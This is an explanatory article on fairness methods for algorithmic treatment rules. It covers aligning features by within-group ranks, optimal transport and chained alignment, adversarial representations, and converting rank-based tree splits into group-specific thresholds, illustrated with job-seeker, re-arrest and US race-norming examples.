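Men and women now have the same average, and a man and a woman can switch order. The man who earned 40 thousand now has a value of 30, and the woman who earned 30 thousand has a value of 40.

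These are also the two people whose course changes under the 35-thousand cut-off. He moves to vocational training, and she moves to the computer course. If vocational training is useful because a person's earnings in francs are low, both now get the wrong course. But if employers underpaid women, her aligned value may describe her skills better than her actual earnings did.

Johndrow and Lum defend alignment with an argument of the second kind. Police stop and search African Americans disproportionately often, so re-arrest is a biased measure of re-offending, by an unknown amount. They argue that without evidence of a real difference, the most reasonable assumption is that risk does not depend on race. They acknowledge that their approach still treats re-arrest as an unbiased measure among people of the same race. For job seekers, the corresponding assumption is that equal ranks in two groups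 mean the same thing. An office can defend this assumption better for some features than for others.

Applying the transformation requires knowing each person's group, including that of every new job seeker. The man and the woman who both earned 30 thousand get aligned values of 20 and 40 only because of their gender. Feldman and colleagues point to a legal difficulty. In Ricci v. DeStefano, an employer discarded the results of firefighters' promotion tests because they had a disparate impact on minorities, and the court held that discarding them was itself discrimination against the majority. Any method that uses group membership to correct a disparity may face the same objection.

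### In what sense this is the smallest change

Many transformations would make earnings independent of gender. One is to give everyone the same value, but earnings would then carry no information for the rule to use. Bearth and colleagues therefore want the aligned feature to stay as close as possible to the original.

Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total change, makes this precise. If we measure the change in a person's value from $x$ to $\tilde x$ by the squared distance $(x - \tilde x)^2$, then matching ranks moves a single numerical feature to a given target distribution with the least total change. The lowest value moves to the lowest target, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on.

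If an assignment reverses the order of two people, swapping their targets lowers the total squared change or leaves it the same. For example, alignment moves one woman's earnings from 25 to 30 and another's from 30 to 40, for a total squared change of $25 + 100 = 125$. Reversing their order would move the first from 25 to 40 and leave the second at 30, for a total of 225.

This result holds for a fixed target, and some targets require smaller changes to the feature than the pooled distribution does. Feldman and colleagues instead used a "median" distribution, which for two groups lies halfway between the groups' values at every rank. In their invented example, women's scores on a college entrance test average 550 and men's average 400. A woman with 750 points and a man with 500, who rank equally high in their groups, both get 625.

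Del Barrio and colleagues identify this halfway distribution as the Wasserstein barycentre, the target that minimises the total squared movement. For the ten job seekers it consists of the values 25, 32.5, 40, 50 and 62.5. The total squared movement is 675, against 878 for the pooled distribution. They also prove that if the probability of an outcome changes only gradually with the feature, the accuracy that the best classifier loses is at most a multiple of the square root of the average squared movement. They add that this is only an upper bound, so it helps in choosing a target but does not determine the choice.

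The choice of target hardly matters for policy trees, because a tree splits people only by whether a value lies above or below a cut-off. Both targets put the ten people in the same order, so they allow the same splits. Johndrow and Lum note that the same holds for any method that depends only on ranks. They recommend the pooled distribution because it lets other users of the data work with the original overall distribution. Bearth and colleagues skip the second step when they build their readable trees and split directly on the ranks. An office can later convert such a split into a separate cut-off in francs for each group.

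### Why a yes/no feature needs a random draw

Ranking fails when many people share the same value. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women have a degree. All men with a degree are tied, and so are all men without one. Johndrow and Lum point out that the method of Feldman and colleagues has no effect here. It gives everyone with a degree one value and everyone without a degree another, so the groups still differ by 20 percentage points.

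The only fixed recodings that would equalise these groups are useless. An office could give everyone the same value, or it could count the lack of a degree as a degree for one group. Any sensible solution has to give different values to some people with identical records.

Johndrow and Lum do this by breaking ties at random. Each value occupies an interval of ranks within the group, and each person draws a rank from the interval that belongs to their value. If the possible values in ascending order are $a_1, a_2, \dots$, a person with the value $a_m$ draws from

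$$\text{Uniform}\bigl(F_{A \mid S}(a_{m-1}, S),\; F_{A \mid S}(a_m, S)\bigr),$$

where the lower limit is zero for the lowest value.

| Group | Share with a degree | Ranks of people without a degree | Ranks of people with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Women | 40% | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 |

Half of the pooled population has a degree, so ranks below 0.5 become "no degree" and ranks above 0.5 become "degree". Men with a degree who draw a rank between 0.4 and 0.5 therefore become "no degree". They are one in six of the men with a degree, or 10% of all men. Women without a degree who draw a rank between 0.5 and 0.6 become "degree", and they are one in six of the women without a degree. In the transformed data, half of each group has a degree.

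The draw also affects features that aren't yes/no. Job seekers of the same age in years are tied, and many people in the Swiss data share certain values of past earnings. Feldman and colleagues left out features whose categories have no natural order. Bearth and colleagues say that such features can be aligned too, although the order of the categories is then arbitrary.

Because the transformation is random, two men with the same degree, age and earnings can end up in different courses. Johndrow and Lum reduce the influence of chance on individuals by creating 50 randomly transformed copies of the data and averaging the predictions. Averaging can undo the alignment when a rule has to choose one treatment. Suppose a computer course goes to everyone with a transformed degree. Over many draws, men with a degree would get a place five times out of six, and men without one would never get a place.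 Women with a degree would always get a place, and women without one would get a place one time in six. If the office instead gave each person the course they get most often, 60% of men and 40% of women would take the computer course, the same gap as before the alignment.

### Aligning a feature only part of the way

Feldman and colleagues found that how much full alignment reduced predictive performance varied greatly between datasets. They measured performance as one minus the average of the error rates for the two outcomes, so guessing scores 50%. When they predicted whether people in the US dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, aligning the features by gender reduced performance from about 74% to 72%. When they predicted credit risk in a German dataset, aligning the features by age group reduced it from about 72% to 50%.

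They therefore proposed partial alignment. Bearth and colleagues use a version that mixes the original and the aligned value:

$$\check A = (1 - \lambda)\,A + \lambda\,\tilde A.$$

The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, which leaves the feature unchanged, to 1, which aligns it fully. An office can learn a rule for each of several weights and choose the one that best balances fairness and policy value. *FairPOT* (2025) applies the same compromise after learning, by moving the groups' predicted scores only part of the way towards each other.

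The gap between the rates changes only when someone's value crosses the cut-off, so it does not shrink in proportion to the weight. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the man who earned 40 thousand gets a value of 36 and the woman who earned 30 thousand gets 34. Neither has crossed the cut-off of 35, so the rates are still 20% and 60%. With $\lambda = 0.6$, their values are 34 and 36, and both rates are 40%. A tree search could still find another cut-off that separates the groups, because their distributions still differ.

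Del Barrio and colleagues give a more extreme example, restated here in terms of earnings. Suppose all men earned between 70 and 71 thousand and all women between 49 and 50 thousand, and the target is the halfway distribution, from 59.5 to 60.5 thousand. With a weight of 0.95, the men's values lie just above 60 thousand and the women's just below. A single split at 60 thousand still assigns all the men to one course and all the women to the other, so the largest possible gap is unchanged even though the feature has moved 95% of the way to the target.

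They propose "random repair" as an alternative, in which each person gets the fully aligned value with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise keeps the original one. The rates then differ by at most $1 - \lambda$ on average, whatever the rule. A weight of 0.95 therefore limits the average gap to five percentage points, even in the extreme example. For the ten job seekers and the 35-thousand cut-off, a weight of 0.5 would give expected rates of 30% for men and 50% for women, half the original gap. The drawback is that random repair adds another lottery, which decides whose earnings are left unchanged. Bearth and colleagues kept to the fixed mixture. Policy value in their data barely changed with the weight, so they saw no need to stop short of full alignment.

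### The evidence from prediction tasks

Feldman and colleagues' method is still used under the name Disparate Impact Remover. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, compared it with three other ways of changing data before learning. In the US income data, women were high earners at 0.36 times the rate of men, both before and after the transformation. Oldfield and colleagues concluded that preserving ranks is not enough to correct entrenched disparities.

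That result is weak evidence about alignment because Oldfield and colleagues calculated the ratio from the recorded incomes, which the method leaves unchanged by design. To test alignment, they would have had to train a model on the transformed features and compare its predictions across groups, as Feldman and colleagues did. In those experiments, the transformation raised the ratio of favourable predictions from below four-fifths to above it in all three datasets.

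Treatment rules need the same kind of test, because any effect of alignment on fairness has to appear in the assignments. The Python package mcf, which is used for causal analysis, offers the same two-step transformation, but its documentation, *Fairness Extensions in Optimal Policy*, labels the feature experimental.

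## What remains when several features are aligned separately

Real treatment rules use several features. The trees of Bearth and colleagues, for example, use age, degree and past earnings. The simplest approach is to apply the ranking procedure to each feature in turn. This achieves separate independence, meaning that each feature alone is unrelated to the group. But the lemma that guarantees equal treatment rates requires joint independence, meaning that the features taken together are unrelated to the group.

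### Two features that reveal gender only together

Suppose half of the men and half of the women are over 40, and half of each group had high past earnings. The men with high earnings are exactly those over 40, while the women with high earnings are exactly those aged 40 or under, perhaps because the older women had gone back to work part-time.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40, high earnings | 50% | 0% |
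| Over 40, low earnings | 0% | 50% |
| 40 or under, high earnings | 0% | 50% |
| 40 or under, low earnings | 50% | 0% |

Age and earnings each already have the same distribution among men and women, so aligning them separately changes nothing. Yet if everyone over 40 with high earnings is offered a computer course, 50% of the men and none of the women get an offer. If the groups are the same size, Cramér's V between gender and receiving an offer is 0.58.

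An even more unequal rule sends people to the computer course if they are in the first or last row of the table, and to the vocational course otherwise. All the men then take one course and all the women the other. Someone who knows only a person's age, or only their earnings, can only guess their gender, but someone who knows both can always tell. The total variation distance between men and women is 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair.

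Separate alignment can't fix this because it preserves the order of each feature's values within each group. If older men earned more than younger men before alignment, they still do afterwards. The procedure changes how each feature is distributed but not how the features relate to each other within a group.

The problem also arises in less extreme data. If age and earnings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of people above the median on both is

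$$\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

If two features have a correlation of 0.5 among men and are uncorrelated among women, a third of the men but only a quarter of the women are above both medians. A course reserved for people above both medians would admit women at 75% of the men's rate, below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

### Why deeper trees can exploit combinations

A tree of depth one uses a single feature, so aligning each feature separately is enough to equalise the tree's rates. A tree of depth two can select people by two conditions together, and a tree of depth three by three. Suppose the normal example had a third feature, also correlated at 0.5 with the other two among men and uncorrelated with them among women. A quarter of the men would be above the median on all three features, but only an eighth of the women.

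The search selects such combinations if they raise policy value. Suppose the job seekers from the earlier example, in which women do better after the vocational course and men after the computer course, have the ages and earnings in the table above. Splitting on age or earnings alone leaves equal numbers of men and women on each side, so the policy value stays at 16. A greedy search would gain nothing from either split, but an exhaustive search at depth two finds the rule that separates all the men from all the women. This rule has a policy value of 17.5, the same as if the tree had split on gender itself.

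Combinations of features can affect other models' predictions too. Johndrow and Lum simulated 10,000 people in two groups, with two features and an outcome that rose with both. Each extra unit of the first feature raised the average of the second by about 82% in one group and 11% in the other. They predicted the outcome by linear regression. Separate alignment brought the two groups' predictions closer together, but the group with the stronger association still had a much longer upper tail of predictions, because high values of the two features tended to coincide. Joint alignment made the two distributions of predictions nearly identical.

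How much this matters depends on the data. Johndrow and Lum acknowledge that separate alignment worked well in Feldman and colleagues' examples. In the Swiss data, it removed most of the association but not always all of it.

### Aligning each feature given the earlier ones

Johndrow and Lum's remedy is chained alignment. It uses the fact that a joint distribution can be built up one feature at a time:

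$$p(a_1, a_2 \mid s) = p(a_1 \mid s)\; p(a_2 \mid a_1, s).$$

The first feature is aligned as before. The second is then ranked among people who have the same group and the same aligned value of the first:

$$\tilde A_1 = F_{A_1}^{-1}\bigl(F_{A_1 \mid S}(A_1, S)\bigr), \qquad \tilde A_2 = F_{A_2}^{-1}\bigl(F_{A_2 \mid \tilde A_1, S}(A_2, \tilde A_1, S)\bigr).$$

If age comes first, a woman's earnings are compared with those of women her own age rather than those of all women. A third feature would be ranked among people in the same group who share the first two aligned values, and so on.

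The second rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every combination of group and aligned age, so it is independent of both. Aligned age is itself independent of the group. Therefore

$$p(\tilde a_1, \tilde a_2 \mid s) = p(\tilde a_1)\, p(\tilde a_2).$$

The right-hand side does not contain $s$, so the features are jointly independent of the group and every rule that uses only them has equal rates.

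The equation also shows that, as a side effect, the aligned features are independent of each other. Johndrow and Lum describe an aligned feature as the part of the original that the group and the earlier features can't predict. In the example of age and earnings, nothing is left of the second feature. All men over 40 had high earnings, so they are tied and draw their ranks at random from the whole range. Half of them end up with low aligned earnings. The same happens in every other row, so each of the four combinations contains 25% of the men and 25% of the women. No rule can separate the groups any more, but aligned earnings are now random.

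Fairness allows the features to depend on each other. In the second step, an office could take the earnings at the person's rank from the distribution for all men and women of the same aligned age, instead of the distribution for the whole population. This would preserve the overall association between age and earnings while keeping the features jointly independent of the group.

Chaining also makes the features harder to interpret. When the number of prior arrests is aligned separately, the result is a race-adjusted number of arrests. Johndrow and Lum see this as a reason some users may prefer separate alignment. After chaining, the number is also relative to the person's age and any other features earlier in the chain.

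### Why the conditional distributions are hard to estimate

Chaining requires the whole distribution of each feature for every combination of group and earlier features. Bearth and colleagues consider these distributions very hard to estimate without strong assumptions, especially when some of the earlier features are continuous. They therefore aligned each feature separately, which only requires ranking people within each group but loses the guarantee.

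The records thin out quickly as features are added. The trees were learned from about 23,700 people aged 24 to 55. Four groups, 32 ages and two degree statuses make 256 combinations, with an average of about 93 people in each. That might be enough to rank past earnings if earnings come last in the chain, although some combinations will be much smaller than the average. One more feature with ten possible values would reduce the average to about nine. If earnings came first, few people would share exactly the same value, so there would be hardly anyone to rank them against on the next feature.

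The alternative is to fit a regression model that describes how each feature varies with the group and the earlier features. A model can use information from similar people, and Johndrow and Lum point out that this makes it possible to protect small groups, or a continuous attribute such as parental income. But if the model is wrong, some dependence on the group remains. They advise against automating this step and recommend checking each model separately.

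### The Broward County experiment

Johndrow and Lum tested chained alignment on re-arrest data from Broward County compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, with race as the sensitive attribute. They put the features with the most complicated distributions first, because the early models in a chain condition on fewer variables and can be more flexible. The order was age, adult prior offences, the three counts of juvenile charges, and sex.

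They ranked people directly by age within each racial category. For the counts, which were mostly zero with a few very high values, they used regression models designed for such data. They used logistic regression for sex. They averaged the predictions over 50 aligned copies of the data.

They checked the result in two ways. The estimated ranks were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for every race, as they should be. Cramér's V between pairs of variables, including race, fell to near zero in most cases. As they note, this second check covers only two variables at a time, so it could miss a dependence among race and two features together, as in the age and earnings example.

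They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the original data without race and on the aligned data. The predicted risks were clearly higher for African Americans with the original data, but their distributions were nearly identical across races with the aligned data.

Accuracy fell only slightly. The area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who was re-arrested than to one who was not, went from 0.72 to 0.71. For comparison, the developer of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool in use at the time, had reported 0.70 on these data. The next table shows the results when Johndrow and Lum predicted re-arrest for everyone with a risk above 50%.

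| Before → after alignment | African American | Caucasian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 67% → 67% | 68% → 68% | 67% → 70% |
| Predicted re-arrest among people not re-arrested | 24% → 18% | 13% → 22% | 12% → 19% |
| Actual re-arrest among people predicted to be re-arrested | 71% → 75% | 67% → 63% | 66% → 65% |

False alarm rates moved closer together, although Caucasians now had the highest rate. The values in the last row moved further apart. After alignment, a prediction of re-arrest was right for 75% of the African Americans who received one and 63% of the Caucasians.

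The experiment shows that chaining six features can work with little loss of accuracy. It doesn't show how much chaining added over separate alignment, which Johndrow and Lum did not try on these records. It also concerned predictions, so it doesn't measure the loss of policy value when a rule assigns treatments.

### Moving all the features at once

The order of the chain affects how much each feature changes, though Johndrow and Lum call it arbitrary because any order produces joint independence. In the age and earnings example, whichever feature comes second becomes the coin toss. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the same asymmetry for the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, the general mathematical form of such a chain. Optimal transport becomes this map when keeping the first feature close to its original value takes absolute priority over keeping the second close, the second over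 the third, and so on. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) uses such maps to construct a person's counterpart in another group.

Optimal transport can also treat all the features equally and move them together. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) extends "total repair", which Gordaliza, del Barrio and colleagues published in 2019. When the groups are the same size, total repair pairs each man with a woman so that the total squared distance between partners, over all features, is as small as possible. Both partners then move to their midpoint. The resulting distribution is the Wasserstein barycentre from the previous section, here computed for several features at once.

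In the age and earnings example, one optimal pairing matches each man over 40, who had high earnings, with a woman over 40, who had low earnings. If 1 stands for high earnings and 0 for low, both get an earnings value of 0.5, and so does everyone else. The aligned data then still distinguish people by age but not by earnings. Another equally good pairing keeps earnings but not age. Any method that achieves joint independence in this example loses one of the two features.

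The guarantee is the same as for an exact chain, so even a deep tree that combines all the moved features treats the groups at equal rates. There are some practical limits:

- The pairing covers only the people in the records. To avoid solving the whole problem again for each new person, De-Diego and colleagues fit a smooth function through the known moves and apply it to newcomers. This assumes that newcomers come from the same population, and equal rates among them are then only approximate.
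- Distances depend on units. If an office measures age in years and earnings in francs, earnings will dominate the pairing, so it has to decide how many francs count as much as a year.
- Yes/no features can take in-between values, such as half a degree.

There is also no single correct way to match people on several features. De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, compare optimal transport, chains and a method based on multivariate ranks. All three reduce to matching ranks when there is one feature, but they generally differ when there are several, because there is no natural way to rank two people when one is older and the other earned more. All three can give the groups the same distribution, but they pair men and women differently, which could change who gets a place.

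Researchers usually approximate the barycentre for large datasets, which makes the guarantee approximate too. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares several approximations by training a classifier on the moved data. Most made the classifier fairer. Methods that work directly with the recorded data points tended to do better on fairness but lost accuracy, while methods based on neural networks tended to keep accuracy but left part of the fairness gap. These tests used classifiers, so it is still unclear how policy trees would perform on such data.

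### Learning a representation that hides the group

Frauen and colleagues avoid estimating distributions. Their method, FairPol, first trains a neural network to turn the permitted features into a short list of numbers, called a representation $\Phi$. This representation should predict the outcome well but contain no information about the sensitive attribute. A second stage then learns the treatment rule from $\Phi$ alone.

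The first stage uses three networks:

- The **base network** computes the representation from a person's features.
- The **outcome network** predicts the person's outcome from the representation.
- The **attribute network** tries to guess the person's group from the representation.

Write $\hat Y_i$ for the predicted outcome of person $i$, $q_s(\Phi_i)$ for the probability that the attribute network gives to group $s$, and $K$ for the number of groups. Training uses three losses, which are quantities to be made as small as possible:

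$$L_Y = \frac1n\sum_i (\hat Y_i - Y_i)^2, \qquad L_S = -\frac1n\sum_i \log q_{S_i}(\Phi_i), \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = -\frac1n\sum_i \frac1K \sum_s \log q_s(\Phi_i).$$

The outcome loss $L_Y$ is small when the outcome predictions are accurate. The sensitivity loss $L_S$ is small when the attribute network gives a high probability to each person's true group. The confusion loss $L_{\text{conf}}$ is smallest when the attribute network gives every group the same probability. With two gender groups, one person contributes 1.20 to this loss if the network gives one group a probability of 90%, and 0.69 if it gives each group 50%.

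Training alternates between two steps. One adjusts the base and outcome networks to reduce $L_Y + \gamma L_{\text{conf}}$, where the weight $\gamma$ sets the importance of hiding the group. The other adjusts the attribute network to reduce $L_S$, which makes it better at detecting any remaining trace of the group, and the next round then has to remove that trace. Because the attribute network takes the whole representation as input, it can detect combinations of features that separate alignment would miss.

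Frauen and colleagues first tested FairPol on 3,000 simulated loan applicants. Credit scores were unrelated to gender, but men's and women's incomes did not overlap at all, so income alone revealed gender. Disparity, the average difference in the rule's output between the groups, fell from 2.42 for an unrestricted rule to between 0.21 and 0.24, depending on the type of score. These figures must be on a scale other than probability, since a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, but they imply a reduction of about 90%. Average policy value fell from 1.24 to about 1.01, close to the 1.03 of the best action-fair rule, although almost all the loss fell on one group.

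The second test used data from the Oregon health insurance experiment. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery that offered free public insurance to about 30,000 uninsured low-income adults. Frauen and colleagues used 24,646 records to learn a rule for assigning the insurance to reduce people's own spending on medical care. The features were age, language, earlier emergency visits, the week the person signed up, and the number of people who signed up with them. The rank correlation between gender and the rule's output fell from 0.129 to 0.015, while the estimated policy value fell from 0.137 to 0.130.

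This is a large relative reduction, but the correlation was low to begin with. Rank correlation also measures only whether one gender tends to get higher outputs than the other. If men's outputs were mostly very high or very low and women's were mostly in the middle, the correlation could be zero even though the distributions differed.

Unlike alignment, FairPol lets an office apply the rule without knowing a new applicant's gender, because the base network does not use the sensitive attribute. But training may not make the network's outputs fully independent of that attribute. Even if one attribute network fails to predict the group from them, a different or larger network might still succeed. The outputs also have no everyday meaning, so a caseworker could not follow a tree that splits on them.

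### Aligning the scores

Bearth and colleagues propose three shortcuts that do without joint independence. An office can align each feature separately, align the scores, or do both. To align the scores, it adjusts the estimated outcome under each treatment, as it would a feature, to have the same distribution in every group. The tree search then uses the aligned scores with the original features.

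This can help because the search gains less from separating the groups. In the example where women do better after the vocational course and men after the computer course, aligned scores would average 16 months for both groups after either course, so a split that only separates men from women would no longer raise the total. The tree also stays readable, since it splits on actual ages and earnings. However, aligned scores are no longer estimates of what each course would do for a person, so the office should calculate the finished rule's policy value from the original scores.

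Aligning the scores alone does not guarantee fairer assignments because the rule still depends on unaligned features. For example, suppose the ten job seekers from earlier sections, five men who earned 30 to 70 thousand francs and five women who earned 20 to 55 thousand, would each work for 15 months after the computer course. After the vocational course, the lowest earner in each group would work for 18 months, and the others, in order of increasing earnings, for 16, 14, 13 and 12.

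Both scores already have the same distribution among men and women, so aligning them has no effect. The best single cut-off on actual earnings is still 35 thousand, which sends 20% of the men and 60% of the women to the vocational course, for a total of 156 months. If the office aligns earnings instead, the best cut-off sends the two lowest earners in each group (40%) to the course, for a total of 158 months. Fairness and policy value both improve, but only because the example assumes that the benefit depends on a person's rank within their group.

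The evidence from Switzerland is similarly discouraging about scores alone, since aligning them barely reduced the disparity and for one outcome slightly increased it.

Aligning a score guarantees equal rates when the decision depends only on that score. A bank that lends to everyone above a certain credit score would approve each group at the same rate after aligning the score. *EquiPy* (2025), a software package, uses this approach for predictions. With several treatments, a rule without a tree could give each person the treatment with the highest aligned score. But this choice depends on how the scores compare, so aligning them separately has the same weakness as aligning features separately. With only two treatments, the office can avoid the problem by aligning the difference between the scores.

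Aligning both features and scores limits both what the tree can distinguish and what it gains from doing so. Aligning each separately still does not guarantee action fairness. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) proposes aligning features and outcomes jointly for prediction tasks, moving them to a common barycentre in one step.

### Testing the finished assignments

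The shortcuts do not guarantee that the final assignments are independent of the sensitive attributes, so Bearth and colleagues recommend testing for this. An office can then choose the procedure that best balances fairness and policy value.

The office should test the rule on people whose records were not used to learn it. It counts how many members of each group the rule assigns to each treatment, then calculates Cramér's V and the Bayes factor. With several sensitive attributes, it should count every combination separately, because equal rates by gender and by nationality can hide a gap for foreign women. If it compares many procedures and picks the one with the lowest V, it should confirm the result on fresh records, since the lowest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too low.

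Checking the features one at a time can miss unfairness in a rule that combines them. In the example of age and earnings, both features would pass, but the rule that admits people over 40 with high earnings would fail with a V of 0.58. A stricter check before learning is to predict the group from all the aligned features together, as Feldman and colleagues did with unaligned ones. The prediction model has to allow for combinations of features. In the same example, a regression that only adds up the effects of age and earnings would do no better than guessing, whereas a tree of depth two would identify everyone's gender.

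A test of the assignments covers only one rule and one population. The office has to run the test again if it learns a new tree or if the mix of job seekers changes.

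## Turning the aligned rule back into readable thresholds

A tree learned from aligned features can split on ranks. Its first split might test whether a job seeker's earnings rank is above 0.4, which roughly means that she earned more than 40% of the people in her own group. A caseworker can't check that without knowing what the others earned. The rank for a degree is even harder to interpret, because it is partly a random draw and has no everyday meaning. Bearth and colleagues say interpretability requires that people can both follow the model's structure and understand its variables. A short tree on ranks meets only the first requirement, so they add a last step that converts every cut-off back into years, francs or degrees.

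### From a rank to an amount in francs

The step runs the ranking backwards. For a cut at rank $p$, the office looks up the original value at that rank in each group $s$:

$$g(p, s) = F_{A \mid S}^{-1}(p, s).$$

Bearth and colleagues call this "CQ-adjustment", after the conditional quantile function on the right-hand side. If someone in the group has exactly the rank $p$, the threshold is that person's value. Otherwise the office takes the nearest ranks below and above $p$ and interpolates between their values:

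$$g(p,s) = a_{\text{low}} + \frac{a_{\text{up}} - a_{\text{low}}}{p_{\text{up}} - p_{\text{low}}}\,(p - p_{\text{low}}).$$

In the example of the ten job seekers, a cut at $p = 0.4$ falls between the ranks 0.25 and 0.5 in each group. For the men, these ranks correspond to earnings of 40 and 50 thousand francs, so the threshold is $40 + \frac{10}{0.25} \times 0.15 = 46$ thousand. For the women, they correspond to 25 and 30 thousand, so the threshold is $25 + \frac{5}{0.25} \times 0.15 = 28$ thousand.

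| | Threshold | Vocational training | Computer course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 46 | 30, 40 | 50, 60, 70 |
| Women | 28 | 20, 25 | 30, 40, 55 |

Two of the five men and two of the five women go to vocational training, as they would under the cut at rank 0.4. Bearth and colleagues show that when features have no ties, the converted trees always give everyone in the records the same treatment as the tree on ranks.

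A tree learned on aligned earnings instead of ranks needs one extra step, which is to convert its cut-off to a rank. The earlier cut-off of 35 thousand on aligned earnings corresponds to a rank of 0.39 in the pooled list, which gives thresholds of 45.6 thousand for men and 27.8 thousand for women.

The interpolation doesn't change the assignments of people in the records, since any threshold from 40 to just under 50 thousand would divide the five men in the same way. It does affect new job seekers, since a man who earned 45 thousand goes to vocational training and one who earned 47 thousand does not. This matters less with thousands of people per group, because the gaps between neighbouring values are usually small. The thresholds can also go out of date. If women's earnings rise and the office keeps the threshold of 28 thousand, fewer than 40% of the women will fall below it.

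### A lottery at the threshold

Ties complicate the conversion because people with the same value drew different ranks. An example from Bearth and colleagues can be restated in terms of age. Suppose a cut at rank 0.33 corresponds to age 31 for one group, and ten 31-year-olds from that group have reached this point in the tree. Eight drew ranks below 0.33 and two drew ranks above it. A plain age threshold would send all ten the same way, which would change the group's rate.

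The paper's solution is a probabilistic split. Everyone in the group under 31 goes left and everyone over 31 goes right. Each person who is exactly 31 goes left with 80% probability and right otherwise.

The probabilities depend on who has reached that point in the tree. Suppose the 31-year-olds in a large group occupy the ranks from 0.25 to 0.35. A first cut at 0.33 sends 80% of them left. If the tree then cuts the left branch at 0.29, the 31-year-olds there have ranks from 0.25 to 0.33, so half of them go each way. Calculating the second share from all the 31-year-olds in the group would wrongly give 40%.

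Splitting on ranks also gives the search more places to cut than splitting on aligned values. An aligned degree has only two values, so a tree can split it in only one way, while the ranks behind it run from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, where 60% of men and 40% of women had a degree, a cut at rank 0.2 would send half of the men without a degree and a third of the women without one to the left, and everyone else to the right. The cut sends 20% of each group left, but a lottery decides which people without a degree go there. Bearth and colleagues describe the larger choice of cuts as added flexibility. An office might prefer to forbid cuts like this one, because it could explain them to the people affected only as chance.

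Because of the draws, the assignments can change slightly each time someone runs the tree. An office would need to draw once per person and keep the result. Otherwise a job seeker at the threshold could get a different course by asking for a second run.

### One tree for each group

The result is a separate tree for each group, so grouping by gender and nationality gives four trees. All four split on the same features in the same order and have the same treatments at the ends of their branches, but their thresholds differ. Bearth and colleagues note that an office can also merge them into one tree that splits on the sensitive attributes first.

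The rule is still easy to apply to one job seeker. With trees of depth three, the caseworker picks the tree for the job seeker's group and makes at most three comparisons. The rule is harder to understand as a whole, because each tree can have up to seven splits, which makes up to 28 thresholds across the four trees, some with probabilities attached.

The thresholds show that the rule uses gender. At earnings of 30 or 40 thousand, a man goes to vocational training and a woman goes to the computer course, because the limit is 28 thousand for women and 46 thousand for men.

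Ranking within groups creates this difference, and the conversion only makes it visible. Bearth and colleagues start by requiring that sensitive attributes have no direct effect on the assignment, and they acknowledge that the final rule takes those attributes as inputs. Their definition of action fairness allows this, but a reader who took the initial requirement as a promise to ignore gender would conclude that the method breaks it.

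### Whose equality

Critics of separate thresholds can argue that two people with the same record should get the same treatment, while supporters can argue that each group should have the same access. A rule can satisfy both principles only in special cases, as the earlier table of three rules showed, so an office usually has to choose between them.

The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter of a 1989 report on employment testing, describes both sides of the American debate about racial preferences. Opponents held that the law deals with individuals and that each person is entitled to be judged on their own merits. They added that a group preference may benefit members who had not been wronged, while the burden falls on identifiable people who had done nothing wrong. Supporters replied that discrimination had worked against people as members of a group. Burke Marshall,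 a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, concluded that the remedy must therefore address the group as well as victims who can prove their own case.

The best argument for separate thresholds for the ten job seekers is that their pay may have been unfair, a point already raised in defence of alignment. If employers underpaid women, a common cut-off treats women and men with the same pay as alike when they are not.

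The best reply is that this is true, but the correction should match the size of the underpayment. Men in the example earned 16 thousand more on average. Suppose the office had evidence that unfair pay accounted for 6 thousand of that. Adding 6 thousand to each woman's earnings and keeping the cut-off at 35 thousand would send two of the five women (40%) and one of the five men (20%) to vocational training, compared with 60% and 20% originally. Alignment removes the whole earnings gap whatever caused it, so on this view it overcorrects unless the entire gap is unjust.

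Defenders of alignment can answer, much as Johndrow and Lum did about re-arrest, that offices rarely have such evidence, and that making no correction assumes there was no underpayment. This answer is persuasive where there is good reason to think a feature measures the groups differently. It is weak for age, because a given age means the same number of years in every group. An office that aligns age needs a different justification, such as a direct commitment to equal rates.

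### The US Employment Service's percentile scores

The Department of Labor's US Employment Service, which supported the state offices that refer job seekers to employers, once applied the first half of this method on a large scale. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average than white applicants on its aptitude test, the General Aptitude Test Battery. According to Gottfredson (1994), in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, the service feared that employers would avoid the test because its results would expose them to discrimination claims. It therefore had scores converted into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and other. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became a percentile of 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else.

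Offices then referred applicants in order of their percentiles. A percentile within the group is the same as the rank in feature alignment, apart from its scale. But the service did not turn this rule back into readable thresholds. According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, it gave employers the percentiles without telling them an applicant's group or the size of the adjustment. For one family of jobs, a percentile of 70 meant a raw score of 283 if the applicant was Black and 327 if the applicant was white. An employer could easily assume that two applicants with a 70 had done equally well. The service also did not tell applicants that their percentiles came from different comparison groups, a practice the report called deceptive.

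In 1986 the Justice Department objected that the conversion was intentional racial discrimination. Gottfredson reports that the two departments agreed to stop expanding it until a National Academy of Sciences committee had reviewed it.

In 1989 the committee recommended that the service keep adjusting scores. Its argument started from the test's modest correlation with job performance, about 0.3 on average. When a test predicts imperfectly, some people who would do well fall below the cut-off. More of them belong to the group with the lower average score, even if the test is not biased against that group.

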